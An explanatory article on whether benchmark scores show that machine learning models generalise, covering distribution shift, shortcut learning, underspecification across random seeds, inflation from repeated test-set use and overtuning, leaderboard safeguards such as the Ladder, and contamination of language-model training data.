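# Testing whether learned and automatically designed models generalise beyond benchmark datasets

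## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves open

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed, shared dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. For example, ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A model assigns each photograph to one of a thousand categories, and its score is the share it gets right. A model generalises when it performs well on data it was not trained on. A benchmark score measures only how well a model generalises to new examples from the same source as its training data. Models with excellent scores can still fail on photographs from another camera or on data from patients at another hospital.

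### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually split their labelled examples at random into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose between candidate models and settings, such as how long to train. They keep the test set aside until the end, and the chosen model's result on it is the score. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the competitive version of this arrangement, in which developers may do anything with the training set and models are ranked by their results on the test set.

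Training and test data are kept separate because a model could score perfectly on the training data by storing every answer. *Model Evaluation 2*, a set of lecture slides by Raschka, describes training error as an optimistically biased estimate of error on new data. Test error is an unbiased estimate, provided that the model and the test examples are chosen independently of each other.

Some notation makes the guarantee exact. Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y its correct label. The distribution P(x, y) is the source of the examples, described by how often each pairing of input and label occurs. For a model f, let the loss ℓ be 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The expected error is the average loss over everything the source could produce:

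R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) from P(x, y).

Nobody can compute this quantity, since nobody has all the examples. The test error estimates it from n of them:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If the test examples are drawn independently from P, the estimate is correct on average and its standard error is √(R(1 − R)/n). A model that labels 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly has an estimated accuracy of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88.1% to 91.9%. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works, which is largely why benchmarks became so useful.

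The guarantee holds only if the test set is independent of the model and future examples come from the same distribution P as the test examples. Independence fails when developers repeatedly consult the same test set, or when test answers leak into the training data. Machine learning researchers call a test set that meets the second condition in-distribution (ID), or "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution from the training data, and the formula above does not cover them.

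Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only average performance. A model with 95% accuracy could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data.

### How distributions differ

A domain is a group of examples with a common origin, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) applies the idea to text, where domains include genres and sub-populations of writers or subjects. For example, reading-comprehension models trained on Wikipedia generalise badly to newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews.

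Distribution shift means that the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on have different distributions, P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y). Because P(x, y) equals both P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y), we can ask which factor has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but the relation between input and label P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a plant-identification app trained on summer photographs may be used in winter, when branches are bare and the light is grey, but each plant's correct label is unchanged. A model that had learned the correct label for every possible photograph would be just as accurate in winter. Real models learn the relation only where they have training examples and extrapolate elsewhere, so they may mislabel winter photographs.

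Label shift occurs when the frequency of the labels, P(y), changes but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, a symptom checker might be trained on data from January and used in July, when flu causes the same symptoms but is much rarer. Suppose that 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever with a cough. By Bayes' theorem, a patient with these symptoms has a 77% chance of flu if 30% of all patients have it, but a 14% chance if only 2% do. The best prediction for the same symptoms therefore changes from flu to not flu.

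Under concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes, so P(y|x) differs whether or not P(x) does. A flat of a certain size on a certain street sells for more than it did ten years ago, so a model that predicted prices perfectly then would underestimate them now, and training it on more data from that period would not correct the error.

Finally, the mix of subgroups can change. If g denotes a subgroup, then P(x, y) = Σ P(g)P(x, y|g), and here only the shares P(g) change. For example, a speech recogniser might mishear 4% of words from young adults and 20% from people over eighty. On a benchmark where nine-tenths of the words come from young adults and the rest from people over eighty, its error is 5.6%. In a care home where four-fifths come from the older group, the error is 16.8%. We could have predicted this exactly from the error rate for each group and the care home's mix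 of speakers, but not from the single benchmark score.

In practice, several kinds of distribution shift occur together. A new hospital may have a different scanner, sicker patients and doctors who apply a diagnosis more strictly, which changes P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) at the same time.

### Shortcut learning

Distribution shift explains how a score can stop applying, but not why models sometimes fail badly under changes that a person would barely notice. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes many such failures to shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on an ordinary test set and badly when the feature no longer predicts the label.

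One demonstration uses images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network trained on these images classifies new images with the same arrangement very well. When the researchers placed the shapes in other positions, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because the network had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the original data: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A test set with the same arrangement cannot distinguish these rules, however large it is. Moving the shapes reveals whether a network relies on location, and varying their size reveals whether it relies on the number of white pixels.

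Geirhos and colleagues therefore arrange decision rules in nested groups. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also succeed on an in-distribution test set, and only some of those still work as people intend when conditions change. The intended rule is a human judgement that the data do not contain. In the toy example, a person would sort by shape, but nothing in the training images favours shape over location. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, would have had difficulty learning the location rule.

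The same problem occurs in real datasets. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a classifier that detects grass appears to recognise cows until it is tested on a photograph of a cow on a beach. One pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly poorly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

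In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues traced the idea of shortcut learning to earlier work on dataset bias and to comparative psychology, including an experiment in which rats seemed to tell colours apart but were smelling the paint. They also predicted that larger datasets alone would not remove shortcuts, and later evidence supports this. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, when the images were withheld. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a panel of multimodal models given only the text of the questions scored 9 to 23 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing.

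A model may answer correctly without the picture because it knows the subject, because it has memorised the question, or because the wording gives the answer away. Only the last is a shortcut like the one in the stars and moons example. The 2025 paper isolates this kind of shortcut by training a text-only model on part of a test set and scoring it on the rest, so that any gain comes from patterns in the benchmark itself. The gain was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding that generates its questions from templates. The gain on MMMU was small, which suggests that knowledge or memorisation accounts for more of GPT-4o's result there.

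*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 medical questions that clinicians had judged unanswerable without the accompanying images. With the images removed, most of the models, including GPT-5, still scored above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, mainly because it often declined to answer, which was the most sensible response without the image.

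### Underspecification

In the star-and-moon example, the model learned to use location, but another run of the same training program might have produced a model that used something else. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this possibility in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call the full procedure for training and validating a model a pipeline, and they call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain.

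As a simple example, the number of infected people early in an epidemic grows roughly as exp((β − 1/D)t), where t is time, β is the rate of transmission and D is the average duration of an infection. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. Many pairs of β and D fit the counts equally well but predict very different peaks.

To look for the same effect in large neural networks, the researchers repeated training, changing mainly the random seed. The seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then ran stress tests, which are tests under deliberately changed conditions. In one experiment, they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. The copies' accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation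 of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was about twenty times as large, at 2.4 points.

A second group of 30 larger models, called BiT, all started from the same model, which had been trained on a far bigger image collection. They differed in the random seed used for a final round of training and in how the initial weights for that round were set. They averaged 86.2% on ImageNet, again with a deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated images they averaged 55.5% with a deviation of 0.8 points, and on images with reduced contrast they averaged 46.2% with a deviation of 1.9 points. So a stronger model and more data reduced the fall in accuracy, but the copies still performed differently on the altered images.

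The size of the effect depended on the test. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual positions and settings, the ResNet-50 copies had an average accuracy of 25.9% and varied by only 0.2 points. Most of the loss under shift was common to all the copies, and the seed explains only the differences between them. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where the training data don't determine which solution a model learns and the result depends on chance, from cases where a shortcut works so well on the training data that every run learns it. In those cases all the copies fail together, so close agreement between seeds is not evidence that a model is sound.

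The researchers found similar patterns outside everyday photographs. Eye-disease classifiers with near-identical test scores diverged on images from a type of camera absent from their training data, and skin-condition classifiers diverged across skin types. Versions of the language model BERT differed in how much they relied on associations between gender and occupation. Models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records differed in their sensitivity to the time of day at which events appeared in the record.

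Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found that nearly all the apparent difference between random seeds was noise from a finite test set. A "lucky" seed mostly produced a model that happened to suit the particular test examples, not a better model. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, and split its test set in two. The quarter of runs with the best results on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02%. Jordan then estimated the true variation in quality by subtracting the variance that would arise if each run made its errors on different images independently. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.15% on the test set, but an estimated 0.033% on the underlying distribution.

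The 2020 result holds after this correction, which also applies to stress tests because they are finite too. Jordan applied it to 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The true standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034% on ImageNet's own distribution and 0.257% on ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces photographs with drawings. The choice of seed therefore makes little difference on data like the training data and more under shift, for reasons Jordan left open.

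Later papers found larger effects in other settings. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the initial weights or the order of the data did not affect in-distribution accuracy but often changed accuracy under shift by ten points or more, and in the most extreme case by over ninety. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds in certified robustness, a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer.

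*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) comes closest to the original design. It adapts a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of read audiobooks, changing only the random seed. The share of words the model got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. Choosing the run with the best audiobook score would have meant choosing the one that did worst on Common Voice.

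On 23 of 30 measures in the same study, changing the random seed affected the accuracy gaps between demographic groups more than a major design choice did. That number fell to 6 after the team expanded the training audio to 960 hours and made it more diverse. Quantity alone does not explain the drop, because going from 100 to 460 hours of similar audio had increased the variation between seeds.

Ordinary error bars don't account for any of this. The interval of 88.1% to 91.9% in the earlier example reflects chance in which photographs were in the test set, but treats the model as fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared the two sources of uncertainty on a 1,000-question benchmark. The margin from sampling questions was ±3.4 points, and variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

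### Generalisation of models and of procedures

A stress test on one trained network shows how that network behaves. D'Amour and colleagues caution against using the result to judge the architecture or learning algorithm, since another training run might produce a network that behaves differently. It is easy to confuse whether a trained model works on new inputs with whether a method for producing models works on new tasks.

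A trained model can fail to generalise even when its architecture does, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a classifier may fail on images from a new microscope, while the same architecture succeeds when trained from scratch on those images. A network may also handle every new photograph of street signs correctly even though its architecture is unsuitable for satellite images.

The second question has become pressing with automatically designed models. Here a search program or an AI system chooses or writes the model, one of its components, or an algorithm for building it. Neural architecture search (NAS), for example, automates the search for a neural network's layout. Other systems produce optimisers, the rules by which a network adjusts its weights during training, or loss functions, which define what training should minimise. The resulting designs are usually meant to be reused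 on problems that were not used in the search.

Testing an automatically designed algorithm applies the split between training and test sets to whole tasks. The algorithm is developed on meta-training tasks, and its designers then test the finished version on unseen meta-test tasks. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two loops. In the inner loop, an algorithm trains one model on one dataset, such as an image classifier on ImageNet. In the outer "meta-loop", an AI agent writes a loss function, sees how well classifiers trained with it perform on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and revises it. The evaluators then use the final loss function to train a new classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset the agent has not seen.

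For an algorithm A, the quantity of interest is

G(A) = E[R_T(A(S_T))],

where T is a task from the population of tasks that matter, S_T is its training set, A(S_T) is the model that A produces from it, and R_T is that model's expected error on the task. The average runs over tasks, training sets and random seeds. A held-out test set on ImageNet estimates R_T for one model on one task. It protects against memorised photographs, but offers no protection against a loss function that suits ImageNet and little else.

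Many evaluations don't test algorithms beyond the datasets used to develop them. Goldie and colleagues examined five collections of tasks for AI research agents, including MLE-Bench and MLGym-Bench, and found that none had separate tasks for testing the finished algorithms (meta-test tasks). Agents developed algorithms on the same datasets used to score them. This is a fair test when the aim is a good model for one dataset, but it overstates the value of an algorithm meant for general use. In Goldie and colleagues' own experiments, algorithms often did worse on the meta-test tasks than on the meta-training tasks used to develop them.

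The relevant sample size also changes. In one of their example tasks, an agent designs parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, using two simulated environments. The evaluators then test the result in two others. The sample size is the number of test environments, two, however many episodes the evaluators run in each.

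## Correcting a score for repeated selection on the same data

If a developer scores many candidates on the same test examples and reports the best score, that score is too high on average, even though each score was a fair estimate.

### Why the best score is too high

Each score is a candidate's true accuracy plus an error that depends on which examples are in the test set. The highest-scoring candidate usually has a large positive error.

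Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 90% and make their mistakes independently. On 10,000 examples, the standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

90% + 3.24 × 0.3% ≈ 91.0%.

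This is about one point too high. On 500 examples the standard error is 1.34 points, and the same calculation gives 94.3% (the exact binomial figure is 94.1%). The winner would again average 90% on new examples, so the apparent gain of over four points is not real.

For k candidates with true accuracy p and n test examples, the expected inflation is roughly

c_k √(p(1 − p)/n),

where c_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. It is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. A thousandfold increase in candidates, from 1,000 to a million, therefore raises the inflation by only half, while cutting the test set from 10,000 examples to 500 more than quadruples it.

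If the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is genuine. The expected inflation then falls to about c_k s²/√(s² + τ²), where s is the standard error of a score and τ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies. If τ is one percentage point, selecting the best of the 1,000 candidates would inflate its score by about 0.3 points on 10,000 examples and 3.5 points on 500.

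These formulas assume that the developer fixed all the candidates before seeing any scores. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with adaptive analysis, where the developer sees how earlier models scored before designing the next one. In theory, adaptive analysis can produce much larger errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) puts the possible error at around √(log(k)/n) for models chosen in advance and as much as √(k/n) for models chosen adaptively.

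For example, suppose a participant submits 1,000 random lists of answers to 10,000 yes/no questions. The best list would score about 51.6%. The participant could instead flip the answers in every list that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 1,000. The combined list would score about 60%, although the participant has learned nothing that would help with new questions.

### Why similar candidates inflate it less

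Candidate models rarely make independent mistakes in practice. If two models give the same answers to nearly every question, an easy test set raises both scores by nearly the same amount, so choosing the higher score inflates the result very little. Choosing among 1,000 identical models would not inflate it.

Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. They then calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. For models fixed in advance, with the average accuracy of 75.6%, the standard calculation gives about 257,000. Accounting for the models' similarity gives about four times as many.

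If ρ is the correlation between two candidates' mistakes, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the worked example, independent candidates with 90% accuracy would be both right or both wrong on 82% of examples. If they were both right or both wrong on 95% instead, the inflation would fall by almost half, to about 0.5 points on 10,000 examples and 2.3 on 500.

Automated searches also produce similar models. Mania and colleagues ran DARTS, a method of neural architecture search, on CIFAR-10 and compared 20 of the networks it evaluated. The networks had an average accuracy of 96.8%, and pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images. If their mistakes were independent, that figure would be about 94%. Accounting for this similarity allowed roughly ten times as many models to be compared on the same data as the standard calculation allows. Similarity gives less protection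 against overfitting when a search tries very different kinds of model.

### What happened when people reused benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each benchmark to check whether this tuning had inflated scores. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could.

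For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of them took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr that were uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They showed each photograph to at least ten crowd workers, who picked out the images that belonged to a given category. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency. The researchers then chose ten images per category, 10,000 in all, so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

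Every model did worse on the new images, losing 3 to 15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random variation in the choice of new images could explain only about one point of each drop.

The drops could have come from adaptive overfitting, meaning that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, or from a difference between the old and new images. To distinguish these causes, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so overfitting should have cost them more. In fact they lost less. On CIFAR-10, the results lay close to the line

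new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%,

so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet the figure was 1.1 points. The rankings also changed little. The top ImageNet model moved to third place, for example, and AlexNet, a much older network, was 64th on both lists.

This is good evidence that the improvements were real. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that it does not exclude overfitting that inflated all the scores by about the same amount, but they thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. When they instead chose the images with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, rather than 11.8 points lower.

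Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching procedure had made the new ImageNet images harder. They compared it to matching coins from two piles, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If we flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and appear to match the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time on later flips.

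Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency. Most of the Flickr candidates were less clear than ImageNet's images, so a high measured frequency was often an overestimate. Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to 40 new workers each and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. After correcting for this difference, they could not explain 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy. The remainder may include both adaptive overfitting and other differences between the images. Recht and colleagues selected images using a noisy measurement and then relied on that same measurement, which is a version of the problem they were studying.

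Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test. It splits each competition's test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, and their private scores determine the final ranking. If participants overfit to the public part, their public scores should exceed their private ones.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Public and private scores agreed closely overall in 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In the exception, the public and private test data did not come from the same distribution. Two more competitions showed large differences between public and private scores among the top tenth of submissions. One had a public test set of only 90 examples,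 and the other had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people.

Some overfitting probably occurred. Public and private scores differed by more than chance alone would predict, especially among the top submissions, but the differences were typically less than one point of accuracy.

One possible reason for these reassuring results is that the models are similar to each other. Another is that researchers mostly build on whatever beats the previous best and ignore small differences between the rest, which limits how much they learn about the test set. The results apply to models that learn from a separate training set, not to language models that may have memorised test items.

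### Tuning directly on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation directly by deliberately using the test set to choose hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to a network's weights. The team tried 30 random hyperparameter configurations for each of eight models on each of five benchmarks, and repeated this 30 times with new splits of the data. Each time, they compared the configuration that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set. The experiment took 36,000 training runs in all.

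Selecting on the test set raised the average reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10. On RTE, a small language benchmark with 2,767 examples in total, the increase was 1.3 to 2.8 points. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the increase was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Rankings changed more when only one model was tuned on the test set than when all of them were. When all the models were tuned on it, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and the top model stayed the same on every benchmark. When a single model had this advantage, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly even if all its scores are slightly too high, but comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on a validation set is unfair. The experiment used only 30 random configurations per search,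 and Fregonara and colleagues caution that methods that learn from earlier results could inflate scores more.

### Overtuning

Tuning on a validation set protects the test score but can still select a poor model. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated this with artificial data, for which they could calculate the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each. The validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps before it began to rise, because further tuning fitted chance features of the sample. On real datasets, the effect of this over-fitting was often as large as the differences between learning algorithms that researchers were trying to measure.

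Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave the problem a formal definition. At each point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Let λ*_t be the incumbent after t trials and test(λ) the true error of the model trained with configuration λ. Overtuning after t trials is

test(λ*_t) − min test(λ*_s), over all s ≤ t.

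Overtuning measures how much higher the current incumbent's true error is than the lowest true error of any earlier incumbent. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement any incumbent achieved over the first configuration. For example, if the true error starts at 20%, falls to 15% and then rises to 17% as the incumbent changes, overtuning is 2 points and relative overtuning is 2/5, or 0.4. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a worse configuration than the one it started with.

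Overtuning occurs only when noise makes a worse configuration look better. A gap between validation and test scores is not itself overtuning, because if every validation score were three points too high, the search would still choose the right configuration.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs. They left out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning had barely improved the true performance, because relative overtuning is unstable when the improvement is close to zero. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, which means the developer would have done better to keep the first configuration. One collection had almost no overtuning, but in two others more than half the runs showed some and over 15% showed severe overtuning.

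To find out what makes overtuning more likely, the team studied 14,400 searches of 500 random configurations each. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer searches also increased the risk, though the effect levelled off. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next configuration, led to overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the overtuning was less severe.

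### Using a final test set once

The simplest remedy is to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, recommends. In practice this means:

1. Set the final test examples aside before the search begins, keeping related examples, such as several scans of one patient, on the same side of the split.
2. Use only the remaining data to train, compare and choose candidates.
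3. Fix the chosen model, the scoring rule and any cut-offs.
4. Score that one model on the final test set, and report the result with its confidence interval, whether or not it is welcome.

If a developer tries something else after a disappointing result on the final test set, that set has become a validation set, and the next model needs a new test set. The final test set must also be large enough to estimate accuracy precisely. For a model with 90% accuracy, a 95% confidence interval of ±1 percentage point requires about 3,500 test examples.

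A final test set corrects the reported score but cannot undo a bad choice. To make a bad choice less likely, the developer needs less noisy validation scores. Cross-validation can provide them by splitting the data into several parts, called folds, and testing on each fold a model trained on the others. The average score is usually steadier than the score from a single split. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, repeating five-fold cross-validation five times reduced the odds of overtuning by about 38% compared with a single split. Stopping the search early helped only a little. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that there is still no generally accepted solution.

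### Nested cross-validation

Small datasets may not have enough examples for a separate final test set. Ordinary cross-validation uses the data more efficiently, but if it also chooses the configuration, the winning score is inflated in the same way as any other best score. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole search inside each round of testing. With five folds, the steps are:

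1. Set one fold aside as the outer test fold.
2. Run the complete search on the other four folds, using a second, inner cross-validation to compare configurations.
3. Train a model with the winning configuration on all four folds.
4. Score it on the outer test fold, which played no part in the search.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds as the test fold, and average the five scores.

The search may choose a different configuration each time, which is fine because the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the search. To get the final model, the developer runs the search once more on all the data.

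Cawley and Talbot stress that model selection is part of fitting a model and must be repeated from scratch for every new training sample. A common mistake is to choose the hyperparameters or input features using all the data and then cross-validate only the final training step, so that each test fold has already influenced the model it is used to test.

The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the computation it requires. Comparing 100 configurations with ordinary five-fold cross-validation takes 500 training runs. Repeating that comparison within each of five outer folds takes 2,500, plus five to train the selected configurations. This is practical for small models but often not for large neural networks.

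### The Ladder leaderboard

A competition cannot keep its test set in a vault, because participants expect to see their scores as they go. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed limiting what those scores reveal. Their algorithm reports a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, η:

1. Calculate the error of the new submission on the test set.
2. If it is lower than the last published error by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
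3. Otherwise, publish the previous error again.

Suppose η is 1 percentage point and a participant's published error is 20%. A submission with an error of 19.4% leaves the published figure at 20%, so the participant cannot tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse. A submission with an error of 18.7% changes the figure to 19%.

This prevents the majority-vote trick described earlier, which depends on learning whether each random list did slightly better or worse than chance. The published error can improve only about 1/η times, so few sequences of feedback are possible, which limits how much the test set can influence later submissions. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the published best score after k submissions is off by at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. With full feedback, the possible error grows as √k. The guarantee is loose in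 practice, because the expression is about 12 percentage points for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples.

Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the margin automatically, by requiring a statistically significant improvement. In a simulated attack, this version's scores were only slightly biased, while those from Kaggle's method quickly became unreliable. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition with little overfitting, the two methods' rankings did not differ significantly.

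A participant with several accounts can get more feedback than the Ladder is designed to give. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave AI research agents less feedback than the Ladder does, telling them only whether each model improved on the best so far.

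## Finding out whether the test was in the training data

If test items were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model's score can be inflated even if the developer used the final test set only once. Contamination is a particular problem for language models because developers train them on text collected from across the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are published.

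### Exact copies, near copies and whole domains

When the training data contain exact copies of test items, a model can recall the answers instead of working them out. Suppose that a share c of the items leaked, and that the model answers a fraction r of these correctly but would have managed only p without seeing them. The score is then too high by

c(r − p).

If a fifth of the items leaked and accuracy on them rose from 60% to 95%, the overall score is 7 points too high. If a stronger model would have scored 90% on those items without the leak and also rose to 95%, its overall score is only 1 point too high. Scores on the other items are unaffected, so a tester who knows which items leaked can exclude those items.

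Near copies, such as paraphrases, are harder to correct for than exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained language models on items that matched test items in content but not in wording. Scores also rose on other items from the same benchmark that had no near copies in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, near copies could raise these scores about as much as exact copies, or more. Removing the leaked items from the benchmark therefore doesn't remove all of the inflation.

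Contamination can also involve a whole domain. A tester might use drawings to test whether a model believed to be trained only on photographs can handle an unfamiliar style, when its training data also included millions of other drawings. The score may be a fair estimate of accuracy on drawings, but it is not evidence that the model generalises to new styles.

### An experiment with known numbers of copies

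In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding exact copies of a test set to the training data. They used the test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, which has 5,000 problems with written solutions. They trained small language models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of this test set. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training).

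With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly any more problems than uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, even though the copies were a smaller part of their training text. The team trained each model on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so 100 copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's text and 2% of the largest model's.

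The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Accuracy on both versions fell to almost zero, however many copies of the original problems the model had seen. The gains came from recall, at least in models this small. Uncontaminated models also solved almost none of the problems, so the experiment cannot show whether a more capable model would learn some mathematics from leaked solutions.

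Contamination affected the loss much sooner than accuracy. Loss here measures how poorly a model predicts the text of the correct solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C) = E + C₀C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation used in training, C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean training data, they estimated E at 3.59. A single copy of the test set was enough to bring almost every model below that figure. The estimate depends on extrapolating from very small models, but it suggests that a leak too small to change a model's accuracy can still leave a measurable trace.

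Later training could hide the contamination. Training for longer on fresh text diluted the copies and weakened their effect. The team also fine-tuned the models, which meant continuing their training on MATH's own, smaller set of training problems. This lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies, left it unchanged at ten, and raised it above ten. Most of the models improved on problems with changed numbers, so they were learning something general while forgetting the memorised solutions. A worse test result after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the earlier result depended on memorisation.

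Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, also affected accuracy. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy for models with ten copies or fewer, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. One wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens without an error, but only a 2% chance of reproducing 400. In the experiment, accuracy did fall more on long solutions than on short ones.

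### Searching for overlapping text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items, usually by looking for a run of consecutive words that appears in both. *CoEval* (2026), which describes a system for generating new test questions, used runs of 13 words. None of its 400 questions shared such a run with 491 items from five public benchmarks, so the system had not copied those items word for word, but the check would have missed a paraphrase.

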